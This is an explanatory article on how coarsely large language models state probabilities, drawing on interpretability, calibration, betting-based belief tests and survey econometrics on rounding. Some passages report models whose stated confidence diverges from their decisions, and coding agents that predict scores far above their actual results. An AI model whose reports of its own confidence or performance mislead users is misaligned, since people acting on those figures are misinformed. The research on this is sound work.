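# What an AI system's rounded probability statements reveal about its beliefs

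## What belief could lie behind a model's stated probability?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions by generating text, and a user can ask for a probability along with the answer. Suppose a user asks whether Lisbon or Milan opened its metro first, and how sure the model is, and the model replies, "Lisbon, about 70%." The answer is right, since Lisbon's metro opened in 1959 and Milan's in 1964. The 70% is harder to check, and nobody knows how fine-grained a measurement it is, or whether it measures anything.

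People usually round the probabilities they state. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and models express doubt, reports that speakers treat multiples of five as round numbers, which listeners take as approximate. Someone whose real figure is 52 can therefore say 50 without misleading anybody, while saying 52 when the figure is 50 implies false precision. Models learned to write from human text, so they may well have picked up this habit, and a model's "70" could stand for 68, 73, or "fairly sure" with no underlying figure.

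A model's stated probability is the number or phrase it writes when someone asks how likely something is. Its underlying belief is the degree of confidence that the stated probability ought to report. This belief may be a number or a range, or the model may have no underlying belief.

### How the number comes out

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe how these estimates are turned into text. The software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling, then appends it and repeats the process with the longer text. In the metro case, the sampled tokens might be "Lisbon", a comma, "about", "70" and "%".

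Two kinds of probability from this process matter here, and neither appears in the reply. The answer-token probability is the probability the model assigned to "Lisbon" at the point where it gave its answer. The number-token distribution is the set of probabilities it assigned to "70", "80", "60" and other figures at the point where it gave the figure.

The user also controls a setting called temperature, T, which sharpens or flattens the lottery. The network produces a raw score x for each token, and the probability of token k is

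p_k = e^(x_k / T) / Σ_i e^(x_i / T)

Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives 50% to "70", 30% to "80" and 20% to "60". At temperature 0.5 the share of "70" rises to about 66%, and at temperature 2 it falls to about 42%, even though what the model has learned stays the same. Keeling and Street conclude that a single report can't directly indicate a belief, because the model could have given any of several numbers. They suggest that the least arbitrary choice is the temperature used in training, typically 1, with no tokens excluded from sampling. Asking a hundred times then deals with the randomness of any single reply, though they see no established reason why the spread of replies should track a belief.

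### What "the model believes 70%" could mean

On one reading, a model's stated probability describes a state inside the network, a quantity that rises and falls with how good the answer looks and that causes the model to state the number it does. There is decent evidence for something like this. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, while it rated its own answers to trivia questions. They found a confidence signal at the line break right after the answer, before the network had processed any request for a rating. When they copied the network's internal activity at that spot from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence dropped, although the question and answer stayed the same. The signal isn't just the probability of the answer tokens, since six measures built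 from token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38%.

On this reading, "the model believes 70%" would be true if the internal state that follows "Lisbon" is at a level that counts as 70%. But internal activity doesn't come in percentages, so the researcher has to supply a scale to convert it. Kumaran and colleagues fitted theirs to the confidence that the model itself stated, so if those statements are coarse, the scale is coarse too.

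A bookmaker would read the sentence differently. A model believes 70% if it acts like someone who does: it pays up to 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if Lisbon came first, and refuses to pay more. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how far this idea goes. They took 500 cases in each of three fields (screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments) and put 16 prompts to each model about every case. Three asked how likely something was and thirteen asked for a decision. Could one hidden number per case, z, between 0 and 1, predict all the replies? For each yes/no decision j they assumed

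logit Pr(yes) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0

where logit(z) is ln(z / (1 − z)). In words, a higher z always makes "yes" more likely, and α_j and β_j fix where the switch happens and how sharply. For highly capable models the predictions put replies in the right order 80 to 95% of the time. For the best of them, the one stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance that all the other replies together gave. That is about the best news available for anyone who wants to take "about 70%" roughly at face value.

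Still, an act reflects both a belief and a threshold for acting on it. Smolin and Wilder describe a model that puts an event at 60% and then turns down a bet on it at 2:1, which pays off on average if the event's probability is above 33%. Their weaker models shifted thresholds in this way when the same choice was framed as a bet, but the strongest largely did not. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, let GPT-4o skip questions and advised it to play safe. It skipped half the time when its confidence, which they derived from answer-token probabilities, was about 77%. At 70% it would skip more often than answer, and an observer who saw only the skip might conclude that it had no idea of the answer.

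In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions without needing to know the probability threshold at which the models act. If a stated probability captures all the information a model has about a diagnosis, also knowing the model's decision should not improve predictions of that diagnosis. They tested four models on four medical diagnosis tasks, and the decision improved predictions in all sixteen combinations. Adding it to the stated probability cut prediction error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, and by about 15% for Llama 4 Scout, a smaller open model. Rounding alone could produce this result, since a model can decide differently at 67% and 73% while reporting 70% for both, but so could other distortions. Yamin and colleagues note that even passing the test would come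 closer to failing to refute the stated probability than to confirming it.

The remaining reading goes straight to the token probabilities. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, use it to define credence, the philosophers' word for a degree of belief. Ask the model "Is it the case that Lisbon's metro opened before Milan's?" Add up the probabilities of every way to assent, as(p), and of every way to dissent, ds(p). Then

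cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If a model's probabilities are 56% for assent, 24% for dissent and 20% for evasions, its credence is the probability of assent with evasions excluded, which is 0.56 / 0.80, or 70%. On this definition, a claim about the model's credence is exactly true or false, to any number of decimal places, regardless of what the model writes about its own confidence.

Keeling and Street object that these probabilities attach to tokens, while beliefs attach to propositions. Rewording a question can change the probability, and a reply of "probably" expresses an attitude that the formula can't represent. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave such phrases out so that they can later test whether a model's hedges match its credence. The effect of wording can be large. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers of five open models fixed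 and changed only the text that came before them. The average token score of those answers rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them.

A model's inner state, betting behaviour and token probability can disagree. In the study of skipped questions, stated confidence and token-based confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each improved the prediction of skipping even after accounting for the other. Kumaran and colleagues call both of them "lossy readouts" of a richer internal state. For Lisbon, then, the token probability could be 90%, the model could bet as if at 60%, and its internal signal could be at the level usual for when it writes 70. "The model believes 70%" would then be true only of the internal signal. Anyone who makes a claim about the underlying belief has to say which of these they mean. The internal quantity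 seems the natural default, because it is the only one that, by definition, produces the report.

"The model" is ambiguous too. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a given case was associated with the particular reasoning text. Part of a stated 70% may therefore be specific to one conversation and not recur in the next.

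### From belief to report

Whatever a model's belief is, some unknown mapping, here called the reporting rule, turns it into text. The rule might round every belief to the nearest ten or the nearest five, or it might produce "about 70%" for anything between 55 and 85. The grain of a report is the spacing of the values to which it is rounded. If the rule rounds to the nearest value, a report of 70 covers beliefs from 65 to 75 when the grain is 10 points, and from 67.5 to 72.5 when it is 5 points. Sometimes the question sets the grain. In the skipping study, the models had to choose among ten classes, each 10 points wide, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Otherwise the grain is visible only across many reports, as heaping, which means that answers pile up on a few round values. Models' reports show heaping, as people's do. A heap at 70 doesn't show which of the beliefs in it were 68 and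 which were 74.

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the share of cases that turn out true. For example, it is calibrated at 70% if seven in ten of the answers to which it assigns 70% are right. To compute the usual summary score, expected calibration error, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

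Good calibration does not prove that a model reports what it believes. Keeling and Street cite the standard reason for doubt, which is that a model could achieve it by imitating a calibrated person. A well-calibrated model may also be rounding. Suppose it has beliefs of 66% and 74% equally often, both are accurate, and it states both as "70%". Then 70% of those answers will be right, and the calibration score will not reveal the rounding.

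### Bounds in place of a single number

Survey researchers have long worked with data that lose part of what they want to know. Take a yes/no question that goes to 1,000 people. Of these, 900 answer, and 540 of them say yes. What share of the whole thousand would say yes? At least 54%, if all the silent ones would say no, and at most 64%, if they would all say yes. The data favour no value in between. Manski and Molinari (2008), in *Skip Sequencing*, a paper on questionnaire design, give the general form, which for this example reads

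P(yes) = P(yes | answered) · P(answered) + P(yes | silent) · P(silent)

The survey gives every term on the right except P(yes | silent), which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The range of possible answers is therefore as wide as the share of people who stayed silent, here 10 points. Surveying ten times as many people would not narrow the range if the same share stayed silent, so this is a different problem from sampling error.

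Econometricians use the term identification region for the set of values that unlimited data could not rule out, given the assumptions. If the region contains a single value, the data and assumptions point-identify the quantity. If it contains more than one value but not every logically possible value, they partially identify it. Partial identification is the practice of reporting the whole region instead of choosing one value from it. For a stated probability, the corresponding set is the consistent range, which contains every underlying belief compatible with the report under given assumptions.

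Assumptions narrow the range. If the people who didn't answer resemble those who did, as statisticians usually assume when they fill in missing answers, the range shrinks to a single value, 60%. A milder assumption, that between 40% and 80% of those who didn't answer would say yes, gives 58% to 62%. Stronger assumptions give narrower ranges but are less credible, and the survey data can't be used to test them because they include nothing from the people who didn't answer.

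When a model says "about 70%", the digits lost to rounding are missing data, like the answers of people who don't respond to a survey. If we assume nothing about how the model reports its beliefs, its belief could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If we assume it rounds to the nearest ten, its belief is between 65% and 75%. If we assume it reports its belief exactly, its belief is 70%. A reader who takes the number at face value is making the strongest of these assumptions, probably without noticing.

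All of them assume that there is a belief to recover, and there may not be. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text has internal states that serve to fit the text, whether or not it is true. Such states can carry information without being beliefs, as tracks in snow carry information about wildlife. Further training that rewards truthful answers may, they think, turn these states into beliefs. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences but judge the evidence inconclusive, partly because a system that has learned to mimic human writing could produce confidence reports without having any confidence. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports that forecasts by the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 14 questions about stocks contradicted one another enough for a bettor to lock in an average profit of 0.0021 per unit staked, some forty times the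 most that rounding could explain. No single coherent set of probabilities lay behind those forecasts. The model could still have had beliefs, since, as Smolin and Wilder remark, human beliefs break the axioms of probability too. A belief might also be a range. If the sceptics are right, we can't say that "the model's belief lies between 65% and 75%", but much of the analysis survives. Grain, heaping and calibration are still facts about reports and outcomes, and coarse numbers are just as harmful to the person who acts on them. The consistent range still bounds whatever finer number best predicts the model's other replies. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their predictions and still deny that the model believes anything.

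## How coarse are the probabilities that models state?

The coarseness of a model's stated probabilities shows only across many answers, so researchers ask for its confidence on many questions and count how often it gives each number. Dai and Wang (2026) did this in *Rescaling Confidence* (later retitled *Beyond 0–100*) for six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models from Meta and two Qwen3 models from Alibaba.

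### Which numbers come back

Each model answered 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), 1,319 school maths problems (GSM8K) and 817 questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). After each answer, it had to rate its confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). The temperature was 0, so the software always took the most probable token.

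| Model | Commonest report | Top three values | Distinct values | Multiples of 5, scale 0–100 | Scale 0–73 | Scale 3–38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85.3% | 21 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 92.1% | 17 | 96.5% | 82.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 78.2% | 28 | 88.7% | 71.2% | 59.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 81.5% | 24 | 90.1% | 74.8% | 62.1% |
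| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 88.6% | 19 | 92.1% | 78.4% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 90.3% | 15 | 95.3% | 82.6% | 68.4% |

Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available numbers, and used most of those rarely. Three numbers made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of each model's reports. If a model used the scale evenly, any three numbers would make up about 3%.

Nearly all of this happened at the top of the scale. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's reports spanned about 12 points, and Gemini's about 7. A stated 70 is rare in such data, so we can learn much more from the counts about how coarse a "95" is than about how coarse a "70" is.

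Dai and Wang changed the scale to test whether models' reports cluster at particular levels of confidence or at round numbers. A model that is 95% sure should say 69 on a scale from 0 to 73, and 36 on a scale from 3 to 38. Only about a fifth of the whole numbers on either scale are multiples of five, yet these made up 71% to 83% of reports on the first scale and 58% to 68% on the second. On the narrower scale, between 9% and 21% of reports fell clearly outside the range. Reports also stayed bunched near 100 when Dai and Wang raised the scale's minimum from 0 to 60. The clustering seems to depend more on the digits than on the degree of confidence they are supposed to express.

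Random sampling doesn't remove the heaps at multiples of five. When Dai and Wang raised the temperature from 0 to 1 on the MMLU questions, the share of multiples of five fell only from 94.2% to 88.1% for GPT-5.2, and from 88.7% to 81.4% for Llama 4 Maverick. In the number-token distributions of Maverick and Qwen3-235B, multiples of five held 92.4% and 94.1% of the probability among the top candidates. A model draws its number from these probabilities, so heaps in the distribution and heaps in the reports will occur together whatever caused them. It therefore seems too strong to take the heaps in the distribution, as Dai and Wang do, as support for the view that heaping comes from how often numbers occur in training text.

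### Is a 0–20 scale better?

Dai and Wang recommend asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20. They compared scales ending at 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the 20-point scale did best for all six models and for a seventh, Llama 3 8B, which they added as a check. They judged the scales by the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception. In a typical experiment, a person says which of two stimuli appeared and then rates their confidence. The quantity d′ measures how well the choices separate the two stimuli. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideally self-aware observer would need for their confidence ratings to separate right from wrong answers as well as the person's do. A ratio of 1 means that confidence draws on all the information behind the choices. Moving from the 100-point to the 20-point scale raised the ratio from 0.92 to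 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Maverick.

Psychologists normally compute d′ from the choices themselves and fit meta-d′ to every level of confidence. Dai and Wang instead split confidence into "high" and "low" at a threshold and derive both quantities from that split, so the ratio doesn't compare confidence with an independent measure of how well the model did the task. The number of answers that count as high also depends on the scale. If "high" means above 90% of the scale, it covers ten numbers on the 100-point scale (91 to 100), two on the 20-point scale (19 and 20) and one on the 10-point scale. A Llama model's most common answer, 90, counts as low. Some of the 20-point scale's apparent advantage could come from where each model's most common answers fall relative to the threshold. The paper lists its reliance on a threshold as a limitation.

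Another of the paper's measures doesn't fit its own counts. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini put 68.4% of its reports at 100, and 79% of those answers were right, against 78% of all its answers. If these are pooled figures, 69.3% of its right answers and 65.3% of its wrong ones sat at 100. Nothing can rank above 100, so even if the model sorted all its remaining answers perfectly,

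AUROC ≤ 1 − ½ · 0.693 · 0.653 − 0.307 · 0.653 ≈ 0.57

The first subtraction is for pairs that tie at 100, and the second is for pairs in which the wrong answer is at 100 and the right one is lower. Dai and Wang report 0.79. Their figures are averages over the three sets of questions, which may explain only a small part of the gap. The same calculation for each set separately gives ceilings of 0.58, 0.63 and 0.64, or 0.62 on average. The reported value for Qwen3-30B also exceeds its average ceiling, but by less (0.74 against about 0.69).

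The accuracies are also odd. Those in the summary are 2 to 4 points higher than the averages of the separate results. GPT-5.2 solves only 78% of the school maths problems and Qwen3-30B only 62%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports 94% on the same test for Qwen3-8B, a smaller model in the same family as Qwen3-30B. GPT-5.2's gain from the 20-point scale is exactly 0.03 at all three temperatures and with all three prompt wordings, whereas results from samples of 1,000 questions usually vary more. These problems don't undermine the basic finding that models' stated probabilities cluster on a few round numbers, which is easy to check by counting and which other researchers have found independently. But the benefit of the 20-point scale needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

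### Other models, and forecasts

In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B sort texts into categories and rate its confidence. On film reviews, it used only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95. It used no more than twelve values on any of the four datasets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, behaved the same way, whether or not it wrote out its reasoning before answering.

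The eight values were 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. Most neighboring values are 5 points apart, but the gap is 10 points between 75 and 85 and 3 points between 95 and 98. If the model reported whichever of these values was nearest to its belief, it would say 75 for any belief between 72.5% and 80%, a range of 7.5 points, compared with 5 points for 70. A single figure for the spacing of a model's stated probabilities is therefore only an approximation.

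Wang and colleagues found similar heaps in three small open models that reason before answering: Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. They collected ten responses to each of a large set of maths questions. The models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of the responses, and the heaps at high values appeared among wrong answers as well as right ones.

There is little evidence on models released in the second half of 2026. *AgentTime* (2026) has coding agents predict their own scores on a programming benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 often predicted something near 80%, regardless of their actual scores. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol predicted scores in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50%, and Claude Opus 5 predicted 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. These are predicted scores rather than probabilities, and a few examples can't establish how coarsely the models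 round. The predictions of 86% do show that a recent model sometimes gives a number that isn't a multiple of five. It would be surprising if clustering at round numbers had vanished within a few months, but these results can't settle whether it has.

Quiz questions are often easy for models, which pushes their stated probabilities towards 100%. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that models forecasting future events mostly gave less extreme probabilities than betting markets did, even when shown the market prices. Probabilities in the middle of the scale, such as 70%, should therefore be more common in forecasts than in quiz answers, and they are the ones that matter most to someone who reads "about 70%" in a forecast.

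Occasionally we can see a model round its forecast. In an example from *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), a model starts from odds of 0.308, multiplies them by 0.85, 0.78 and 1.12 for three pieces of evidence, and gets odds of 0.229. It converts these into a probability of 0.186 and then submits 0.19. Here the model rounds to the nearest percentage point, rather than the usual five. Even the 0.186 may not have been its underlying belief, since it could have chosen the three multipliers as roughly as it might have chosen a final answer.

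The prompt may also affect how coarse the probabilities are. The instructions in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a testing and training environment for forecasting models, include "Be granular—distinguish 0.6 from 0.7", and the sample answer is 0.63. Forecasts made under such instructions may not be as coarse, or as fine, as the probabilities that a different prompt produced on school maths.

Training can also affect which probabilities a model states. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, rewarding each copy by a different scoring rule. All five rules were proper, which means that a forecaster expects the best score by stating exactly what it believes, so in theory the copies should have learned the same thing. All of them gave low probabilities more often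 than the original model did, but they distributed their forecasts over the scale differently. The training may have altered beliefs as well as reports, and the experiment can't separate the two. It also didn't count round values. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a rule describing how one version of a model reports its beliefs will hold for the next version.

### What a phrase covers

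Models often write "likely" or "almost certain" instead of giving a number. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability each of eleven such expressions stands for, ten times per expression, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of human readers. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and gave almost exactly the same values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave higher values for the other expressions. "Possible" averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people, and the models disagreed most on that word. The average values of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96% for models and 85% for people. A reader who takes a model's "unlikely" in the ordinary human sense will therefore tend to assume a lower probability than the model attaches to the word.

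Petridis and colleagues then ran the translation in both directions. They drew a random number between 0 and 100 and asked the model for a word or short phrase to describe it. In a separate query, they showed the model its own phrase and asked for a number. If 83 becomes "very likely" and "very likely" becomes 90, the round-trip error is 7 points. Over 150 trials per model, the average error ranged from 4.49 points for GPT-5.5 to 27.71 for Llama 3 8B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 6.02, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 15.02. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points, and four of the 19 models did worse.

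These errors give a rough idea of how wide a phrase is. If a model has k phrases that each cover an equal stretch of the scale, each stretch is 100/k points wide. If the model also translates each phrase back to the middle of its stretch, the mean error for random numbers is a quarter of that width, or 25/k. The width is therefore four times the mean error, so an error of 4.49 corresponds to phrases about 18 points wide, and Haiku's 15.02 to phrases about 60 points wide. These widths are overestimates if some of the error comes from inconsistent translation. GPT-5.5 gave back 15 different numbers, and if it had used 15 equal stretches with perfect consistency, each would have been about 7 points wide. A typical phrase from the best of these models therefore covers perhaps 7 to 18 points, which is roughly as coarse as a number rounded to the nearest ten, or a bit coarser. Phrases from the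 small models can cover most of the scale.

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) inferred what models mean by words such as "likely" from how they use them, rather than by asking about the words in isolation. They collected 115 expressions with the values that people give them, prompted models to answer questions using such expressions, and checked which answers were right. They then fitted a number to each expression so that the numbers predicted correctness as well as possible, with similar expressions pulled towards similar values. On science questions, GPT-4o's "very likely" got 0.355, against 0.853 for people. "Almost certain" got 0.677 against 0.920, and "likely" got 0.000 against 0.655.

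The published values for GPT-4o's phrases don't show that it is right about a third of the time when it writes "very likely". They run exactly from 0 to 1, and each is a whole multiple of 1/31 to three decimals, which is what would result if two-decimal scores spanning 0.31 had been stretched to fill the scale. If that happened, the order of the phrases is informative, but the numbers themselves mean very little. "I think" ranks well above "very likely", the reverse of the human ranking. In another test, on school maths, Duan and colleagues scored GPT-4o's phrases by the values people give them and got an AUROC of 0.41, which means that answers with more confident wording were, on the whole, slightly more likely to be wrong.

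The two studies are compatible because the number a model attaches to a phrase is different from the accuracy of the answers in which it uses that phrase. Models have more or less learned what the words mean to people, but they are much less reliable at choosing the word that fits the case. The round-trip result shows how wide a range of probabilities a model's "likely" could represent only if the model picks phrases for its own answers the same way it picks them for a number it is given.

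### Why models heap

One possible explanation is that models picked up a habit of rounding from human text. The habit doesn't seem to extend to all numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that when models were asked simply to choose a number from a range ending at 100, those that had gone through instruction tuning (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) practically never chose a multiple of ten. Before this tuning, models chose multiples of ten about as often as an even spread would predict. If assistants avoid round numbers when they pick a number but favor them when they rate their confidence, the cause can't be a general preference for common tokens such as "90" and "95". The habit would have to be specific to talk about confidence, which is plausible because people write "95% sure" far more often than "93% sure".

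A habit like this can survive training that is meant to correct it. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, a process in which the model tries out responses and training makes the well-rewarded ones more probable. The reward fell with the squared distance between the stated confidence and the outcome. Average calibration improved, but the heaps stayed. The reason is visible in the formula for how strongly training pushes towards the confidence value i:

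push_i = π_i · (u_i − J)

Here π_i is the probability that the model writes value i, u_i is the expected reward for writing it, and J is the model's current average reward. Suppose the model gets a certain kind of question right 60% of the time, but writes 95 in 99% of cases and 60 in the other 1%. The push towards 60 is about 0.0012. If it wrote the two numbers equally often, the push would be about 0.031, roughly 25 times stronger. This kind of training can therefore hardly teach a model to use numbers that it almost never tries. When Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples with confidence values spread evenly over the scale, it tried about twice as many different values per question in later training. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports "highly quantized" confidences from one training method and a broad spread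 from another. Developers can therefore at least partly change how coarse a model's stated probabilities are.

The model may instead have a finer figure and round it when reporting, as the forecaster did with 0.186 and as people do to avoid false precision. The 20-point scale can test the simplest version of this idea. Each step on it is worth 5 percentage points, so a model that simply rounded its belief to the nearest 5% should give equivalent reports on both scales, with 19 in place of 95, for example. Dai and Wang found more varied reports on the 20-point scale. They measured variety by entropy, which can be converted into the number of equally common values that would show the same variety. On the MMLU questions, this number rose from 2.8 on the 100-point scale to 7.2 on the 20-point scale for GPT-5.2, and from 3.9 to 8.1 for Maverick. Multiples of five still made up 61% of GPT-5.2's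 reports, although on this scale they stand for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. If these counts are sound, the model is not just rounding a fixed percentage, and the numerals available to it help determine which degree of confidence it expresses.

Alternatively, a model may state round probabilities because its confidence is no finer than that. A model that can't tell a 68% case from a 72% case gains nothing from using the numbers between 65 and 75. The best evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B, with the preparatory fine-tuning, to state its confidence in four formats. On maths tests, the AUROC was 79.6% with "low", "medium" and "high", 84.1% with whole numbers from 0 to 9, 86.1% with probabilities in steps of 5 points, and 86.3% with steps of 1 point. Moving from three words to 5-point steps clearly helped to tell right answers from wrong ones, but moving to 1-point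 steps added almost nothing to this. The finer steps did reduce calibration error, from 12.1 to 8.6 points. This is one small model after special training, and a larger one could well make finer distinctions.

On this evidence, heaping has more than one cause. The five-point grid may be about as fine as a small model's information about its own accuracy allows, but lack of information can't explain why models use only two or three values when a different scale or some fine-tuning gets them to use more. A habit tied to stating confidence explains that better, and it makes beliefs harder to infer from reports. If a model rounds to the nearest five, a 95 means a belief between 92.5% and 97.5%. But if it writes 95 whenever its confidence is high enough, the belief could be anywhere from 100% down to 80% or lower, and counting reports won't show where that range ends.

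## How do survey researchers turn a rounded answer into a range?

Economists who work with surveys also have to interpret rounded answers. Someone who puts the chance of living to 75 at 70% may have rounded a little or a lot, and the answer alone doesn't show which. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, Manski and Molinari (2010) proposed using all of a person's other answers to infer how much that person rounds. Someone who answers 35% to one question and 62% to another evidently rounds only a little, so their 50% probably means something close to 50%. A 50% from someone who only ever answers 0%, 50% or 100% could mean anything from 25% to 75%.

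### The percent-chance questions

This works only if each person answers many questions, as they do in the US Health and Retirement Study, which has interviewed Americans over 50 every two years since 1992. Each wave of interviews includes about 20 to 40 questions about the percent chance of future events, such as living to 75, losing a job within the year, leaving an inheritance of at least $10,000, or a rise in the value of mutual funds. The interviewer first explains the scale using tomorrow's weather. A person might say 10 percent if they think rain is very unlikely, or 80 percent if they think there is a very good chance of it. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Ying 2017), a bachelor's thesis that replicates Manski and Molinari's paper of the same title, quotes this script. Both examples are multiples of ten, which may have encouraged rounding.

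Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, pooled the seven waves from 2002 to 2014. The question about living to 75 drew 56,497 responses:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| 50 | 21.9% |
| 0 or 100 | 20.4% |
| 25 or 75 | 8.2% |
| 10, 20, 80 or 90 | 27.0% |
| 30, 40, 60 or 70 | 12.0% |
| 5, 15, 85 or 95 | 4.2% |
| 35, 45, 55 or 65 | 1.0% |
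| Any other number in 1–24 or 76–99 | 1.3% |
| Any other number in 26–74 | 0.1% |
| No answer | 3.8% |

About 98.5% of the numerical answers are multiples of five. This share is higher than for any of the six models in Dai and Wang's counts, though the models were rating their own quiz answers while the survey respondents were judging their life expectancy. People chose 25 and 75 far more often than 35, 45, 55 and 65 combined, presumably because they think of 25 and 75 as "one in four" and "three in four".

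Giustinelli and colleagues give an example of how rounding can mislead researchers. Suppose two people's estimates of their chance of living to 75 are 40% and 60%, and both round to the nearest 25%. Both say 50%. If the second person works longer hours because they expect to live longer, a researcher will look for some other cause, since the two expectations seem identical. If the estimates were instead 37% and 38%, the first person would say 25% and the second 50%, so a difference of one percentage point would look like 25.

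### One person's answers, read together

Manski and Molinari's rule finds the finest rounding a person used in a group of questions and assumes they rounded all their answers in the group that way. Ying quotes the details. If the person gave only 0s and 100s, every answer gets a range of 50 points either way, cut off at the ends of the scale. If they also answered 50, but nothing finer, the margin is 25 points. At least one other multiple of ten reduces it to 5 points, and at least one other multiple of five reduces it to 2.5. If any answer is a number such as 37, the researcher takes all of the person's answers at face value. If the only answers that aren't multiples of five lie in 1–4 or 96–99, the researcher treats answers near the ends of the scale as exact and gives the rest a margin of 2.5 points. Anyone who didn't answer gets the range from 0 to 100.

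If all of a person's answers are multiples of ten, survey researchers read a stated 70 as the range [65, 75]. If the answers are all multiples of five but not all multiples of ten, they read it as [67.5, 72.5]. If any answer is not a multiple of five, such as 37, they read it as exactly 70.

The rule's weakness is that one unusually precise answer can narrow a person's range, and people who answer more questions are more likely to give one. Ying applied the rule to 6,713 responses about living to 75 from the 2006 wave. When only the health questions determined the grain, 39% of the responses got a range 5 points wide, 37% got one of 10 points and 9% got one of 50 points. When all the percent-chance questions counted, the shares were 59%, 17% and 1%, although the people and their answers about living to 75 were the same. (Ying's figures differ a little from the published ones, apparently because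 of a coding slip in the original that affects answers of 5 and 95.) The extra questions may have revealed real precision. But a person who usually rounds to tens and once said 35 about an inheritance would also get a narrow range for a health question, and that range may be too narrow.

### Are rounding habits stable?

The later paper by Giustinelli and colleagues uses much more data per person. Over seven waves, the average respondent gave about 107 answers: 66 about personal finances, 22 about the economy and 19 about personal health. Pooling these answers makes sense only if people's rounding habits last over the years. The economists checked this by taking the twelve questions that appeared in every wave and sorting people into seven categories by their least rounded answer, from no answers to numbers like 37. Between one wave and the next, 41% to 44% of people stayed in the same category,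 and 79% to 81% stayed in the same or a neighboring one. Even between 2002 and 2014, the figures were 39% and 78%.

Much of this stability, which Giustinelli and colleagues call remarkable, would arise by chance. About three quarters of respondents fall into two neighboring categories, for people whose finest number was a multiple of ten or a multiple of five. If everyone had been assigned a category at random in both 2004 and 2006, in the proportions seen in those years, about 30% would have landed in the same category both times, and about 71% in the same or a neighboring one. The actual figures were 42% and 80%. So rounding habits do persist, but a single survey wave measures them noisily. Part of the noise comes from the sorting, because one stray multiple of five puts a person in a different category. This is a reason to pool the waves and to require more than one finer answer before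 putting someone in a finer category.

The answers of 100 people drawn at random also showed that many people use finer numbers near 0 and 100 than in the middle, a pattern that a single wave had been too small to reveal. The table above fits this when we leave out 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 and look at each region separately. Among the remaining answers below 25 or above 75, about 4% are not multiples of five and another 13% are multiples of five but not of ten. In the middle, the shares are about 1% and 8%. The table also shows that more people gave 10, 20, 80 or 90 than gave 30, 40, 60 or 70, but that could simply mean that more of them had beliefs in those regions. People may use finer numbers near the ends because the difference between 1% and 3% is a tripling of the risk, while the difference between 51% and 53% rarely matters.

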